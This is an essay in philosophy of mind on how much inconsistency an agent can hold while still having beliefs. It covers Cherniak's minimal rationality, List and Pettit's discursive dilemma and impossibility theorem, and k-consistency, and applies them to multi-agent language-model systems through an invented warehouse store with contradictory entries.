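# How Much Inconsistency an Agent Can Carry: Minimal Rationality in Groups and Language-Model Systems

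## Attitudes, consistency and how a group comes to contradict itself

Minimal rationality is the least consistency, inference and fitting action that a system needs in order to have beliefs and goals at all. Philosophers of mind worked the idea out for individual people. Nobody's beliefs are free of contradiction, and nobody draws every conclusion that follows from them, yet people plainly do believe things, so the entry requirement must lie well below perfect logic. (Christopher Cherniak, whose conditions are the best known, asked for some consistency but not all.)

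The same question arises for groups. A company can promise a delivery date in one document and rule it out in another, and a team of AI agents can keep a shared record with contradictory entries. Does a group that contradicts itself still believe anything? It may believe whatever the contradiction doesn't affect, or there may never have been a group believer, only people or programs with their own opinions. To choose between these answers, we need an account of what belief requires and of how groups come to contradict themselves, which can happen even when every member is consistent.

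### What an agent has to get right

An agent is a system that has beliefs and goals and tends to act on its goals as its beliefs suggest. Its beliefs, goals and intentions are its attitudes, which are states that represent how things are or direct what the system does. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List counts a system as an agent if it has states that encode how things are, has states that encode how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. In his example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The conditions don't mention brains or consciousness, and List thinks that firms, courts, states and some robots can meet them.

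A collective is a group of people or of AI agents considered as one possible agent. Many groups are not agents. List excludes the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing about what they do. He also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They act together, but in his view the individuals remain the agents.

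Philip Pettit, List's co-author on much of the theory of group agency, sets three kinds of standards for how well a system has to perform to count as an agent. Its beliefs have to respond to evidence (attitude to evidence). Its beliefs and goals have to fit together, so that it does not hold contradictory beliefs or pursue goals it believes are jointly impossible (attitude to attitude). And it has to act as its beliefs and goals require (attitude to action).

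Pettit illustrates the standards with a simple robot that scans a surface for fallen cylinders and sets upright any it finds. In a thin sense, the robot believes that a particular cylinder has fallen, and its goal is to have them all standing. It could fail each of the standards. If it keeps reaching for a cylinder that its camera shows is already upright, its belief doesn't fit the evidence. If it registers the same cylinder as both upright and fallen, its attitudes conflict and don't determine whether it should go to that cylinder. If it registers a fallen cylinder and has a clear path but spins in circles, it fails to act as its attitudes require.

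A robot that sets cylinders upright still counts as an agent if it occasionally knocks one off the edge of the table, but not if it bumps around at random. The threshold for agency lies somewhere between these cases. Inconsistent attitudes about a single cylinder make that threshold hard to place, because the robot may still handle all the others perfectly well.

A set of claims is consistent if all of them could be true together. It is complete, relative to a list of yes-or-no questions, if it answers each one by including either the claim or its denial. Inferential closure means accepting everything that follows from what one already accepts, and partial closure means accepting some of it. No finite reasoner can achieve full closure, because infinitely many claims follow from any one claim. Full closure would also make contradictory beliefs useless for guiding action, because in classical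 logic a contradiction entails every claim. A robot with full closure that contradicted itself about one cylinder would accept that every cylinder has fallen and that none has, and would have no more reason to move than to stay put. If real agents can tolerate some contradiction, it is partly because they leave many conclusions undrawn.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use a weaker notion of consistency, which requires only that a set never contain both a claim and its denial. They point out that the set "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" passes this test, although its three claims cannot all be true. Closure exposes the contradiction because it adds "Q", which follows from the first two claims, to a set that already contains "not Q". A system that draws few inferences can therefore hold a contradiction that nobody would find by looking for a claim and its denial.

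### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Pettit uses an example with three voters, A, B and C, to set out the problem for groups. The voters judge three claims, p, q and r, and then the conjunction "p and q and r".

| | p | q | r | p and q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no |
| B | no | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each voter is consistent, since each rejects one of the three claims and therefore rejects their conjunction. But if the group takes the majority view on every question, it accepts each of p, q and r but rejects "p and q and r".

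List and Pettit illustrate the same pattern of votes with three employees who own a company together and have to decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. A different majority of two accepts each condition, so each employee rejects one condition and votes against the sacrifice. The group therefore endorses every reason for buying the guard but unanimously declines to buy it, even though no employee has made a mistake.

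This is the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars, including Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, had found it earlier in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. In their example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges find that the contract was valid, two find a breach, and only one finds both. The defendant is therefore cleared if the court counts votes on the verdict, but liable if it counts votes on each ground separately.

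A group can get into this position even if it votes on the issues at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes. In June, after another majority vote, it announces that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Unless the party is willing to borrow, its earlier decisions more or less commit it to those cuts, but the September majority may well vote against them. Any organisation that keeps its past decisions on record and goes on making new ones runs this risk, which grows as the decisions accumulate.

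One might suspect that majority voting is to blame, and that a cleverer rule would avoid the trouble. List and Pettit proved that the problem is more general. They consider any rule that takes the members' judgments as input and gives the group's judgments as output, and they place three conditions on it:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for any combination of opinions that the members might bring, provided that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and closed under inference.
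- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if members swap opinions with one another, so nobody's opinion counts for more than anybody else's.
- **Systematicity.** The group settles each claim solely by who accepts that claim, and it applies the same standard to every claim.

They proved that no rule meeting all three conditions can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed. The result holds for any group of two or more, as long as the agenda includes two independent claims, their conjunction and the denial of that conjunction.

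To prove this for a group of three, suppose the first member accepts both P and Q, the second accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, which contradicts "not both P and Q". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it rejected the denial, and closure then requires it to accept P, which it also rejected. The same argument works for larger odd-numbered groups. In an even-numbered group, suppose half the members accept "P and Q" and the other half accept its denial. The group must then accept both claims, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

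The theorem shows that no rule of this kind guarantees consistency while meeting the other conditions, not that groups are usually inconsistent. Many combinations of opinion cause no difficulty, and a group can also give up one of the conditions, for instance by voting only on the premises and deducing the rest. Systematicity is the condition most open to challenge, and List and Pettit call it demanding, but later work has shown that the difficulty can arise without it. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, start from results with weaker conditions: no one member dictates the outcome, the group follows its members when they are unanimous, and it settles each claim by the votes on that claim, possibly by different standards for different claims. For some agendas, no rule can meet even these conditions and guarantee consistency. The theorem founded a field that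 is still growing, and *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends the question to judgments about what must or might be the case.

List and Pettit reject the idea that a group could simply live with the contradiction. They argue that judgments so far from rational could hardly guide what the group does. This seems right for the employees and their guard, since the group's judgments support both buying it and not buying it. But List and Pettit are discussing a small set of questions that all bear on one decision. The same employees may have coherent views on the lease, the payroll and the summer holidays, and the theorem does not rule out the company acting on those.

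### A store that many subagents write to

Language-model systems are increasingly structured like organisations. A language model is a program that produces text and, with suitable tools, can also carry out tasks such as searching files or running code. A system can run many copies of it at once. Each copy is a subagent, with its own task and its own context (the text available to it). A subagent has no access to another's findings unless they are passed on, so such systems often keep a shared store, a record of claims that the system's parts write to and read from.

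*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sealed environment, but all shared a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The designers had learned the value of a shared record from an earlier project, in which the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the work's progress.

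Not every such system is a promising candidate for a collective agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) distinguishes agents that use one another like tools, sending a prompt and getting back a result, from agents that interact as long-lived peers, each with its own goals and no clear hierarchy. Current models do well when they use one another like tools but struggle as peers. If one main agent calls on helpers as tools, the main agent is the natural place to look for the system's beliefs, but a group of peers has no such agent, so the best candidate is the shared store.

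A small invented case makes the difficulties easier to see. Suppose a company has a language-model system run its warehouse. Several subagents handle deliveries, stock counts, orders and messages to customers, and they share a store with six entries:

1. The pump is in stock.
2. The pump is not in stock.
3. If the pump is in stock, order 12 ships today.
4. Order 12 will not ship today.
5. An unrelated fact, say the hour at which the loading bay opens.
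6. Another unrelated fact, say the date of the next forklift inspection.

Different subagents wrote entries 1 and 2. One may have read a delivery note while the other looked at an empty shelf, so that each was responding sensibly to the evidence it had. Both entries concern the same pump at the same moment. (If one described the morning and the other the afternoon, both could be true.)

The store contains two contradictions. Entries 1 and 2 contradict each other directly. Entries 1, 3 and 4 also cannot all be true: the pump is in stock, if it is in stock the order ships, and the order will not ship. These three have the same form as the set that passes List and Pettit's weaker test. A program that searched the store for pairs of opposite entries would find the first contradiction and miss the second.

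Voting could have produced only one of the two contradictions. Any two majorities in the same group share at least one member, so entries 1 and 2 could not both win a majority unless somebody accepted both. Entries 1, 3 and 4 could all win majorities even if every subagent were consistent. For example, one subagent might think that the pump is in stock and the order will ship, a second that the pump is in stock and the order will not ship, and a third that the pump is not in stock and the order will not ship. Each of the three entries then gets two votes out of three. Entries 1 and 2 clash because the store accepts whatever a subagent writes and no procedure compares a new entry with the old ones, so in this respect a shared store can do worse than a committee that votes.

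### When a claim belongs to the collective

Two subagents in the warehouse system have reported different things about a pump, but this isn't enough to conclude that the system contradicts itself. Members of a group can disagree without any contradiction in what the group itself has adopted. When a court rules by two votes to one, one judge dissents, but the court still has a single, consistent ruling. List makes the general point that members of a group agent may be in deep and lasting conflict, even about what the group is for, and that this does not count against its being an agent as long as treating it as one remains indispensable for explaining what it does. A group can also contradict itself when its members agree on a question, as happened with the three employees, who were unanimous about the pay sacrifice.

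Whether a group is consistent then depends on what it takes for the group to adopt a claim. The most familiar way to adopt one is by voting. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares several protocols for groups of language-model agents that discuss a problem in rounds. Under the consensus protocols, the agents finish when half, 66 per cent or all of them agree, depending on the protocol. Under the voting protocols, each agent casts a single vote, ranks the final answers, spreads up to 25 points among them, or lists the ones it approves of. These methods give a definite result, but they decide one problem at a time and don't prevent a later answer from contradicting an earlier one, as happened with the political party.

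A vote is also less reliable when the voters are not independent. Language-model agents often share a model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for cases where many agents reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning and outvote a minority that has it right. The group's view is then consistent, and in Pettit's terms the failure lies in how the group responds to evidence.

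A group can also adopt an attitude through an authorised member, as a company does when a director signs a contract. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* treats this as a way out of the impossibility theorem that gives up anonymity. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses a language-model version, in which a representative agent receives its peers' answers and an instruction to "synthesize the collective input of all agents into a single, coherent conclusion". In a system with a shared store, the counterpart of the signature is an authorised write, meaning an entry made by a subagent with the standing to make it, in a place that the others treat as settled. Martin's proof-writing team had both ordinary and authorised writes. Any agent could leave a note in the database, while a finished proof went to the main branch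 of a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked it. If two helpers had left conflicting notes about whether a lemma was provable, the disagreement would have been between them and would not have affected the main branch.

Finally, a collective might adopt a claim by acting on it. If the warehouse system packs order 12 and books the courier, it is treating the pump as in stock, whatever label entry 1 carries in the database. This criterion fits the idea that beliefs exist to guide action, and it can reveal attitudes that no member has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses a standard kind of learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses whatever the critic rates highly, and the critic's only objective is to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave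 as though they did. However, the same action can fit several beliefs, and a subagent that books a courier on its own initiative may have committed the company no more than a junior clerk would.

None of these criteria works for every system, and an entry can meet one but fail another. The authorised write is the easiest to check in practice, since the designers decide who may write what and where, but it means little if the rest of the system ignores the entry. The clearest case of adoption is an entry that a subagent had the authority to make and that other subagents rely on when they act.

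On this account, whether the warehouse system contradicts itself depends on its design. If the store is only a notepad, entries 1 and 2 are reports awaiting a decision, and the system has no view about the pump yet. If every subagent may write to the store and every other subagent treats what it writes as fact, the system has adopted both claims. The dispatch subagent reads entries 1 and 3 and packs the order, while the subagent that answers customers reads entry 4 and writes to apologise for the delay. A subagent that looks up the forklift's inspection date still gets the same answer every time.

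## Some consistency, but not all: Cherniak's minimal rationality

The warehouse system contradicts itself about a pump but gives consistent answers about a forklift. Whether it can still have beliefs depends on how much consistency belief requires. Philosophers had tended to require either perfect logic or none at all. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argued that both positions leave us unable to predict what anyone will do, and that belief requires something in between.

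Cherniak started from the fact that people predict one another fairly well. In one Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes needs to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. Watson throws a smoke bomb into the room and shouts "fire", and Holmes watches her run to the hiding place. He predicted this without knowing anything about her brain, by assuming that she wanted the photograph, believed that fire would destroy it and would act accordingly. Pedestrians trust their lives to the same kind of reasoning when they step onto a crossing in front of a car.

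### An argument by elimination

If belief requires no rationality, the simplest theory is that people believe exactly the statements they would affirm. (Bertrand Russell held a version in which affirming a statement means inwardly feeling assent to it.) This theory would let us predict what people say when asked, but almost nothing else, because they could believe any number of contradictions, draw no conclusions from them and never act on them. Holmes's opponent might affirm that the house is on fire and that fire destroys photographs, and then do nothing about it.

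Now suppose that belief requires perfect rationality, meaning that an agent must perform every apparently appropriate action. An action is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. Nobody who is ever careless or forgetful meets this standard, so Holmes would have to conclude that his opponent had no beliefs. Being more careful wouldn't be enough, because finding the appropriate action sometimes requires a deduction that no human can complete. Cherniak called this limit on every real reasoner's memory and time the finitary predicament, and it would apply even to a creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the end of the universe.

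So we can't predict anything by attributing beliefs to agents if we require no rationality of them, and nobody would count as having beliefs if we required perfect rationality. But we do attribute beliefs to people, and the predictions we make this way often succeed. Cherniak concluded that we must be using a standard between these two, and that we are right to use it.

This argument depends on the premise that attributing beliefs must help with prediction, which some philosophers reject. It also leaves a very wide range of possible standards. Cherniak said he was concerned more with the ceiling on required rationality than with the floor, because other philosophers had ignored the ceiling. For a collective whose records conflict, the floor is more pressing.

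### The minimal conditions

Cherniak stated a condition on action and derived conditions on inference and consistency from it. Each has an ideal counterpart, which he rejected.

| | Minimal condition | Ideal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions. | The agent would perform all of them. |
| Inference | The agent would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate. | The agent would make all of them. |
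| Consistency | If inconsistencies arose among its beliefs, the agent would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of them. | The agent would eliminate any inconsistency that arose. |

An inference is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would help the agent choose actions that satisfy its desires. The word "would" matters in all three rows, because a system whose behaviour happens to fit a set of beliefs doesn't meet the conditions if it would have behaved the same way whatever it believed.

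These conditions alone are too easy to meet. A creature that moves at random will eventually do some things that are appropriate to any given set of beliefs, just as Pettit's robot might occasionally set a cylinder upright while bumping around the table. Cherniak therefore added that an agent must not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. He called this requirement negative rationality and added a similar one to the condition on inference.

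Belief requires at least some inference. Suppose someone supposedly believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that they are standing below the dam and will drown if it breaks. They want to live, but they never conclude that the dam will break. They may still run away on a whim, but they can't run because of what they believe about the rain and the dam. If all their beliefs were like this, the beliefs would not guide any of their actions, and nobody would have a reason to attribute them. The example is about someone who is generally unable to draw conclusions, since Cherniak accepted that real believers sometimes miss even obvious and useful ones.

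An agent's inferences also have to be useful. From any claim p one can validly deduce "p and p", then "p and p and p", and so on. A reasoner who did only this would avoid mistakes without learning anything useful, and Cherniak denied that it could have beliefs. An agent therefore needs some ability to pick questions worth asking as well as to answer them. It can't always pick them by reasoning, because it would first have to reason about which questions to reason about. Habit or natural selection has to settle some choices in advance.

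The case for requiring some consistency is similar. If an agent could hold unlimited contradictions, for any belief we might use to predict its behaviour, it could also hold a conflicting belief and act on that one. Cherniak applied this requirement to direct contradictions and to what he called tacit ones, like the one among entries 1, 3 and 4 in the warehouse store. He thought a standard that ruled out only direct contradictions would be as useless for prediction as no standard.

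These conditions are all necessary for having beliefs, but Cherniak did not claim that they are sufficient. A spreadsheet can flag and delete some conflicting entries, which is roughly what the consistency condition requires, but it has no goals and attempts no actions. Meeting that condition therefore does not show that a system has beliefs.

### Against full consistency

Several well-known philosophers seemed to ask for much more. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka gave a logic in which agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. He said the logic applied to the real world only to the extent that our world resembles one where everyone follows up the consequences of what they know. Cherniak commented that the logic therefore doesn't apply at all. Most of the consequences of any belief are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime.

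Donald Davidson doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. Cherniak thought this was false, because conflicting preferences are often the best explanation of what people say and do. Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance treats a system as an agent when we can predict its behaviour by attributing rational beliefs and desires to it. He went further than Davidson, concluding of a person who avows contradictory beliefs that "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse" (quoted in Stich, 1985, *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*).

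Cherniak gave three reasons against requiring full consistency. The most straightforward is that we don't in fact require it, since one contradiction never leads us to say that a person has no beliefs. Stich supports this with an experiment by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. They showed people four cards, each with one half masked, and asked which masked halves they would need to see to decide whether every card with a circle on the left had a circle on the right. Only 5 of 128 university students got it right. Some who had chosen a single card then unmasked that card and another, saw that the other card made the rule false, and still insisted that they had only needed to see the one they had chosen. It would be very strange to say that these people had no beliefs about the cards, since they defended their answers with some vigour.

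Another reason is that if we required full consistency, we could no longer use people's beliefs to predict what they do. Only creatures that find much of mathematics trivial, or that take on new beliefs with extreme caution, could meet the requirement. Even a modest set of beliefs is impractical to check with a truth table, which has one line for every combination of true and false claims. For 140 logically independent claims, the table needs 2 to the power of 140 lines, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, which recounts the example from Cherniak's 1986 book, an extremely fast computer would take 20 billion years to finish the check.

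Finally, Cherniak argued that it would be irrational for a finite creature to try to remove every contradiction from its beliefs. Someone who spent all their time looking for contradictions would neglect things that matter more, such as staying alive. This argument concerns how a sensible agent should spend its time, not what having beliefs requires. But it would be odd if an agent had to manage its beliefs foolishly in order to have any.

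In Cherniak's account, reasoning well means making all the feasible inferences that seem useful, and people can fall short of that and still have beliefs. A mathematician may have proved "p" and "if p then q", need q for the next step, and fail to notice that it follows. The mathematician has reasoned badly but still believes p. Likewise, a company can deserve criticism for contradicting itself and still be an agent.

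Davidson and Dennett may not have held the view that Cherniak attacked. Cherniak quotes Davidson as requiring only "a large degree" of consistency, but argues that the rest of Davidson's discussion assumes more. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, list both philosophers alongside Cherniak as defenders of a minimal standard, and say that hardly anyone accepts a standard of perfect rationality. If they are right, the serious disagreement is over how much rationality, short of perfection, a believer needs.

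### Dennett's challenge and the reply

In 1971 Dennett asked "what will guide our choice" of a standard if we give up on perfection. Someone who says that a believer must accept some consequences of a belief but not others needs a reason for drawing the line there, and Dennett asked what that reason could be for a particular person, for earthlings or for ten-year-old girls.

Cherniak replied that the reason comes from the particular subject's psychology. We already have a rough theory of which inferences people find easy, which he called a theory of feasible inferences. From "if the pump is in stock, the order ships", most people can infer that if the order doesn't ship, the pump isn't in stock. It is harder to see the equally valid inference from "something is such that, if it is red, everything is heavy" to "if everything is red, everything is heavy". Missing the easiest inferences often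 enough counts against a subject's having any beliefs, but missing a conclusion that would take longer than the life of the universe to reach does not.

The rest of the reply depends on the structure of memory. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) took from psychology a distinction between a small active memory and a large store. Active memory holds about six items, such as randomly chosen words, and loses them within half a minute unless the person repeats them. The store has no practical limit, but beliefs in it are nearly inert. They can't serve as premises or affect behavior until the person recalls them.

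Suppose Jones, in the middle of a long proof, shows that a = b and later that b = c. He then wonders whether a = c and can't work it out, though he would still affirm both results if we asked. We would explain his failure by supposing he wasn't thinking of both results when he needed them. If we put both in front of him and he still claimed not to see that a = c, we would suspect that he was insincere or hadn't understood the question.

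Smith makes a more dangerous mistake. To check whether a petrol tank is empty, he looks inside by the light of a match. He believes that flames ignite petrol, because he uses matches to light bonfires, and he believes that the match has a flame, because he wouldn't touch its tip. Cherniak suggests that Smith has filed the first belief under ways of starting fires and the second under sources of light, and that he searched only the second file. This explanation from memory also accounts for why people often act against a belief and then in line with it again. If we said instead that Smith lacked one of the beliefs at the fatal moment, we would have to say that such people change their minds each time.

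Beliefs in active use therefore face a stricter test than stored ones. Cherniak argued that this must hold for any creature with a similarly divided memory, not just for humans. People don't compare their stored beliefs with one another, so contradictions build up unnoticed. They can remove a contradiction only by recalling the beliefs involved and considering them together. If people were no better at spotting contradictions among active beliefs than the minimum for the whole set, they could not keep the whole set up to that minimum. Experiments by the psychologist William McGuire fit this account. Simply asking people to state related beliefs tended to make those beliefs more consistent.

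People also have to recall the right beliefs into active memory, not just reason well about the ones already there. If a person recalled beliefs at random, their actions would be chaotic even if they reasoned perfectly about whatever came to mind. People can't search their whole memory each time, so they have to group beliefs by subject and search only some of the groups. As a result, contradictions between beliefs in different groups tend to persist. Daniel Hoek has since developed this part of Cherniak's view.

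This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. The standard varies between subjects because their abilities vary, much as how much we expect people to lift depends on their strength. But it leaves open how many easy inferences a subject may miss. It can also become circular, since we find out which inferences a subject can make by watching what it concludes from beliefs we have already attributed to it.

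### Is "some but not all" too vague?

The philosopher Anthony Appiah doubted that Cherniak's conditions were rich enough to characterise agency. His worry applied more strongly to the version in the 1986 book, which requires that an agent whose beliefs contain inconsistencies "would sometimes eliminate some of them". An agent that removed a few inconsistent beliefs, and only on Tuesdays, would satisfy this condition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

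The condition is only necessary, so the Tuesday reasoner may fail to be an agent on other grounds. The theories of inference and memory also help, because a reasoner that has two flatly contradictory beliefs in mind on a Wednesday and ignores the conflict has missed something it could easily have noticed. But someone could reply that the reasoner's psychology makes Wednesday corrections infeasible. If we fit the standard too closely to each subject's abilities, we can excuse any failure by calling it an inability. We then have to return to the argument by elimination and ask whether attributing beliefs still helps to predict what the reasoner does on the other six days.

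Cherniak thought that some vagueness was useful. The word "fragile" is vague, but calling an antique chair fragile gives someone a good reason not to sit on it, even if nobody has measured how much weight it will bear. Cherniak's conditions settle the clear cases, ruling out a system that acts at random and admitting a person with one unnoticed contradiction. The warehouse store is a harder case because it contains two contradictions among six entries, and Cherniak's wording does not settle whether that is too many. Other standards are more exact. For example, k-consistency rules out every contradiction that k or fewer claims produce.

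The encyclopedia raises a further problem. An inference might be obvious to Alice but not to a typical human, and Cherniak's theory of memory describes the typical human. He did refer to the psychology of the particular subject, so he could hold Alice to her own abilities. The problem is harder for collectives because hardly any collective is typical. A three-person firm and a team of a thousand language-model agents, for example, remember and infer in very different ways.

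### A belief has to react

Cherniak set a condition on a whole set of beliefs, while Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, sets one on each belief. She wants to avoid attributing too few or too many beliefs to people. If a state counts as a belief only when it mostly responds to evidence, leads to the right inferences and guides action, many of people's convictions don't qualify. If sincere assertion is enough, nothing separates beliefs from things people imagine or merely accept. A lawyer, for example, may accept at work that a client is innocent, whatever the evidence, but not assume it outside work.

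She proposes that a belief can be irrational, isolated or inert, but that when the believer's mind detects an incoherence, there is pressure to remove it. The detection need not be conscious, and the repair can be automatic. Imagination isn't under the same pressure. Someone can imagine that the butler did it, and an hour later that the cook did, and feel no need to settle the matter.

Bergamaschi Ganapini tests the proposal on an example from Andrew Huddleston. Andrew seems convinced that people who fail to look each other in the eye during a toast will have seven years of bad sex, though he also knows that this is false. Huddleston calls the superstition a "naughty" belief. She denies that it is a belief, because Andrew has noticed the conflict and feels little pressure to resolve it.

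The evidence for such pressure comes largely from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash with one another or with what they have done. People sometimes relieve it dishonestly, by avoiding news that might upset their views, becoming more confident in the face of contrary evidence, or inventing explanations for their behaviour. Bergamaschi Ganapini counts all of these responses as signs of minimal rationality, since these people are still trying to make their attitudes fit together, even if they end up less rational overall. This makes her condition easy to meet in one respect, but it is stricter than Cherniak's in another, because he allows an agent to leave some contradictions alone, while she expects a reaction whenever the agent detects one.

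Her view handles the Tuesday reasoner well. If the reasoner notices a contradiction on Wednesday and does nothing about it, it never believed both claims. But a system that never detected contradictions would not violate her condition, however contradictory its beliefs, so her view still needs something like Cherniak's minimum requirement.

### Objections to any threshold

Smithies and colleagues deny that belief requires even minimal rationality. They agree that psychology has not refuted a minimal standard, because even the most pessimistic research on human reasoning finds that people often reason well. Their objection is that we can conceive of believers who don't meet it. Human irrationality, they argue, is continuous with more extreme forms that don't exist but could. David Lewis imagined a madman whose mental states have quite different causes and effects from other people's. Smithies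 and colleagues extend the idea to whole communities of madmen whose beliefs are not even minimally rational. They say it would be chauvinism to deny that these people have beliefs just because they don't work as we do. They also think our concept of belief is partly first-personal, because we experience our beliefs as feelings of conviction.

Cherniak's conditions can still be useful even if such a community is conceivable. If a system's supposed beliefs bear no relation to its inferences or actions, an observer has no evidence for attributing one set of beliefs to it over another. Introspection cannot safely replace that evidence. Bergamaschi Ganapini cites research suggesting that people often misjudge their own mental states, and that they can feel convinced of something they accept without believing. Feelings are even less help with a company, because it is unclear what would count as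 the company's own feeling of conviction, as opposed to its directors'.

Stich accepts that blatant inconsistency makes us doubt that we have understood what someone believes, but he explains this doubt differently from Dennett. He suggests that when we attribute beliefs, we assume that the other person or system resembles us in relevant ways. We can imagine making the mistake about the masked cards ourselves, so we can easily describe it in terms of beliefs. Such descriptions fail only for errors that we can't imagine making.

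If Stich is right, people could judge a board of directors and a system of language-model agents differently even if both held the same contradictory records, because the board's confusion is more familiar to them. That may well describe how people react, but it is a poor basis for a threshold, since their judgment of the system would change as they got used to it, even if the system stayed the same.

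### Groups and machines with other memories

Cherniak's argument against requiring perfect rationality applies to any finite agent, including companies and language-model systems. His account of what to require instead has to be adapted for them, because it depends on how human memory works and what humans find difficult in logic.

Cherniak's distinction between active and stored beliefs applies fairly well to a system of subagents. He allowed that a mind might have several working memories, and in such a system each subagent's context serves as one. The shared store resembles long-term memory, since an entry affects nothing until a subagent reads it. On this comparison, the store can contain some contradictions, but a subagent with entries 1 and 2 in its context should notice the conflict. If it packs the order as though the pump were there and, in the same step, tells the customer that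 the pump is missing, that counts more heavily against the system than the two entries did when they were unread.

Human groups show the same difference. The three employees who accepted every reason for buying the guard and then declined to buy it had all their judgments in front of them at once. The political party made its decisions on tax, defence and other spending over nine months. By Cherniak's standard, the party's inconsistency is easier to excuse, at least until someone reads out the January and June announcements at the September meeting.

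Each subagent may be able to infer from entries 1 and 3 that order 12 ships today, but the system won't draw that conclusion if one subagent reads entry 1, another reads entry 3, and neither tells the other. The system is then in a position like Smith's with the match. A theory of feasible inferences for a collective therefore has to describe who reads what and who talks to whom, which may matter much more than how clever the members are.

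Machines can also check some sets of claims very quickly. The warehouse store involves four independent claims (about the pump, the order, the loading bay and the forklift), so a complete truth table has sixteen lines. A program could find almost instantly that no line makes all six entries true. For larger sets, modern software can often check thousands of claims without writing out the table, though it still cannot finish some much smaller sets in a reasonable time. The entries would first have to be in a form that the program could compare, which takes some work if the subagents write in ordinary English. Cherniak noted that a system that could search its whole memory would face problems quite unlike ours.

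The argument that an agent has better things to do than look for contradictions is much weaker when its store is this small. A system that never checks can be criticised for that, but it may still have beliefs. Suppose two warehouse systems have the same contradictory entries and behave the same way, but one has a consistency checker that nobody has switched on. Attributing beliefs predicts both equally well, and it would be odd to say that only the system without the checker has beliefs. The theory of feasible inferences seems more useful for predicting a system's mistakes than for setting a stricter standard for belief in more capable systems.

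Cherniak's discussion of memory also suggests when a contradictory collective might be more than one believer. He thought we might see a split personality if a person's beliefs fell into a few large, sharply separate compartments. The compartments could overlap a good deal and still belong to different persons, provided that each contained sufficiently fewer contradictions and missed inferences than the combined set. The subagents that dispatch orders and those that answer customers could become two believers in this way if they never read each other's entries and disagreed about most of the stock. If they disagree about one pump and share everything else, treating them as two believers removes only a couple of contradictions, so the system is better described as one believer with contradictory beliefs about that pump.

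## Grading contradictions: how many beliefs it takes to produce one

Cherniak's "some, but not necessarily all" gives no way to compare two believers who both contradict themselves. Someone who believes that a shop is both open and closed seems more seriously inconsistent than someone whose household accounts contain forty figures that can't all be right. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, measures this difference by counting the beliefs it takes to produce a contradiction. The fewer it takes, the more blatant the contradiction.

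A minimally inconsistent set is a contradictory set of claims that becomes consistent no matter which claim is removed. The claims "p", "q" and "not both p and q" form such a set. The claims "p", "p and q" and "not p" don't, because "p" and "not p" still contradict each other when "p and q" is removed. The measure grades an agent by the number of claims in the smallest minimally inconsistent set among its beliefs.

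A single self-contradictory claim, such as "p and not p", scores 1. A claim and its denial score 2, and "p", "if p then q" and "not q" together score 3. Four independent claims and the denial of their conjunction score 5. List also imagines a set of beliefs whose smallest contradiction takes 1,589 claims, an inconsistency hardly anyone would call blatant.

An agent is k-consistent if its beliefs include no minimally inconsistent set of k or fewer claims. The believer with the 1,589-claim contradiction is therefore 1,588-consistent, and a fully consistent agent is k-consistent for every k. List suggests that k-consistency for a reasonably large k may be the best a human can hope for.

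He calls the measure "rather simple and crude", and its result depends on how information is divided into entries. In the warehouse store, entries 1, 3 and 4 (the pump is in stock; if it is in stock, order 12 ships today; order 12 will not ship today) produce a contradiction of size 3. If a subagent had combined entries 3 and 4 into one, the same information would have produced a contradiction of size 2. Database designers can decide what counts as one entry, but nobody knows how to count a person's beliefs.

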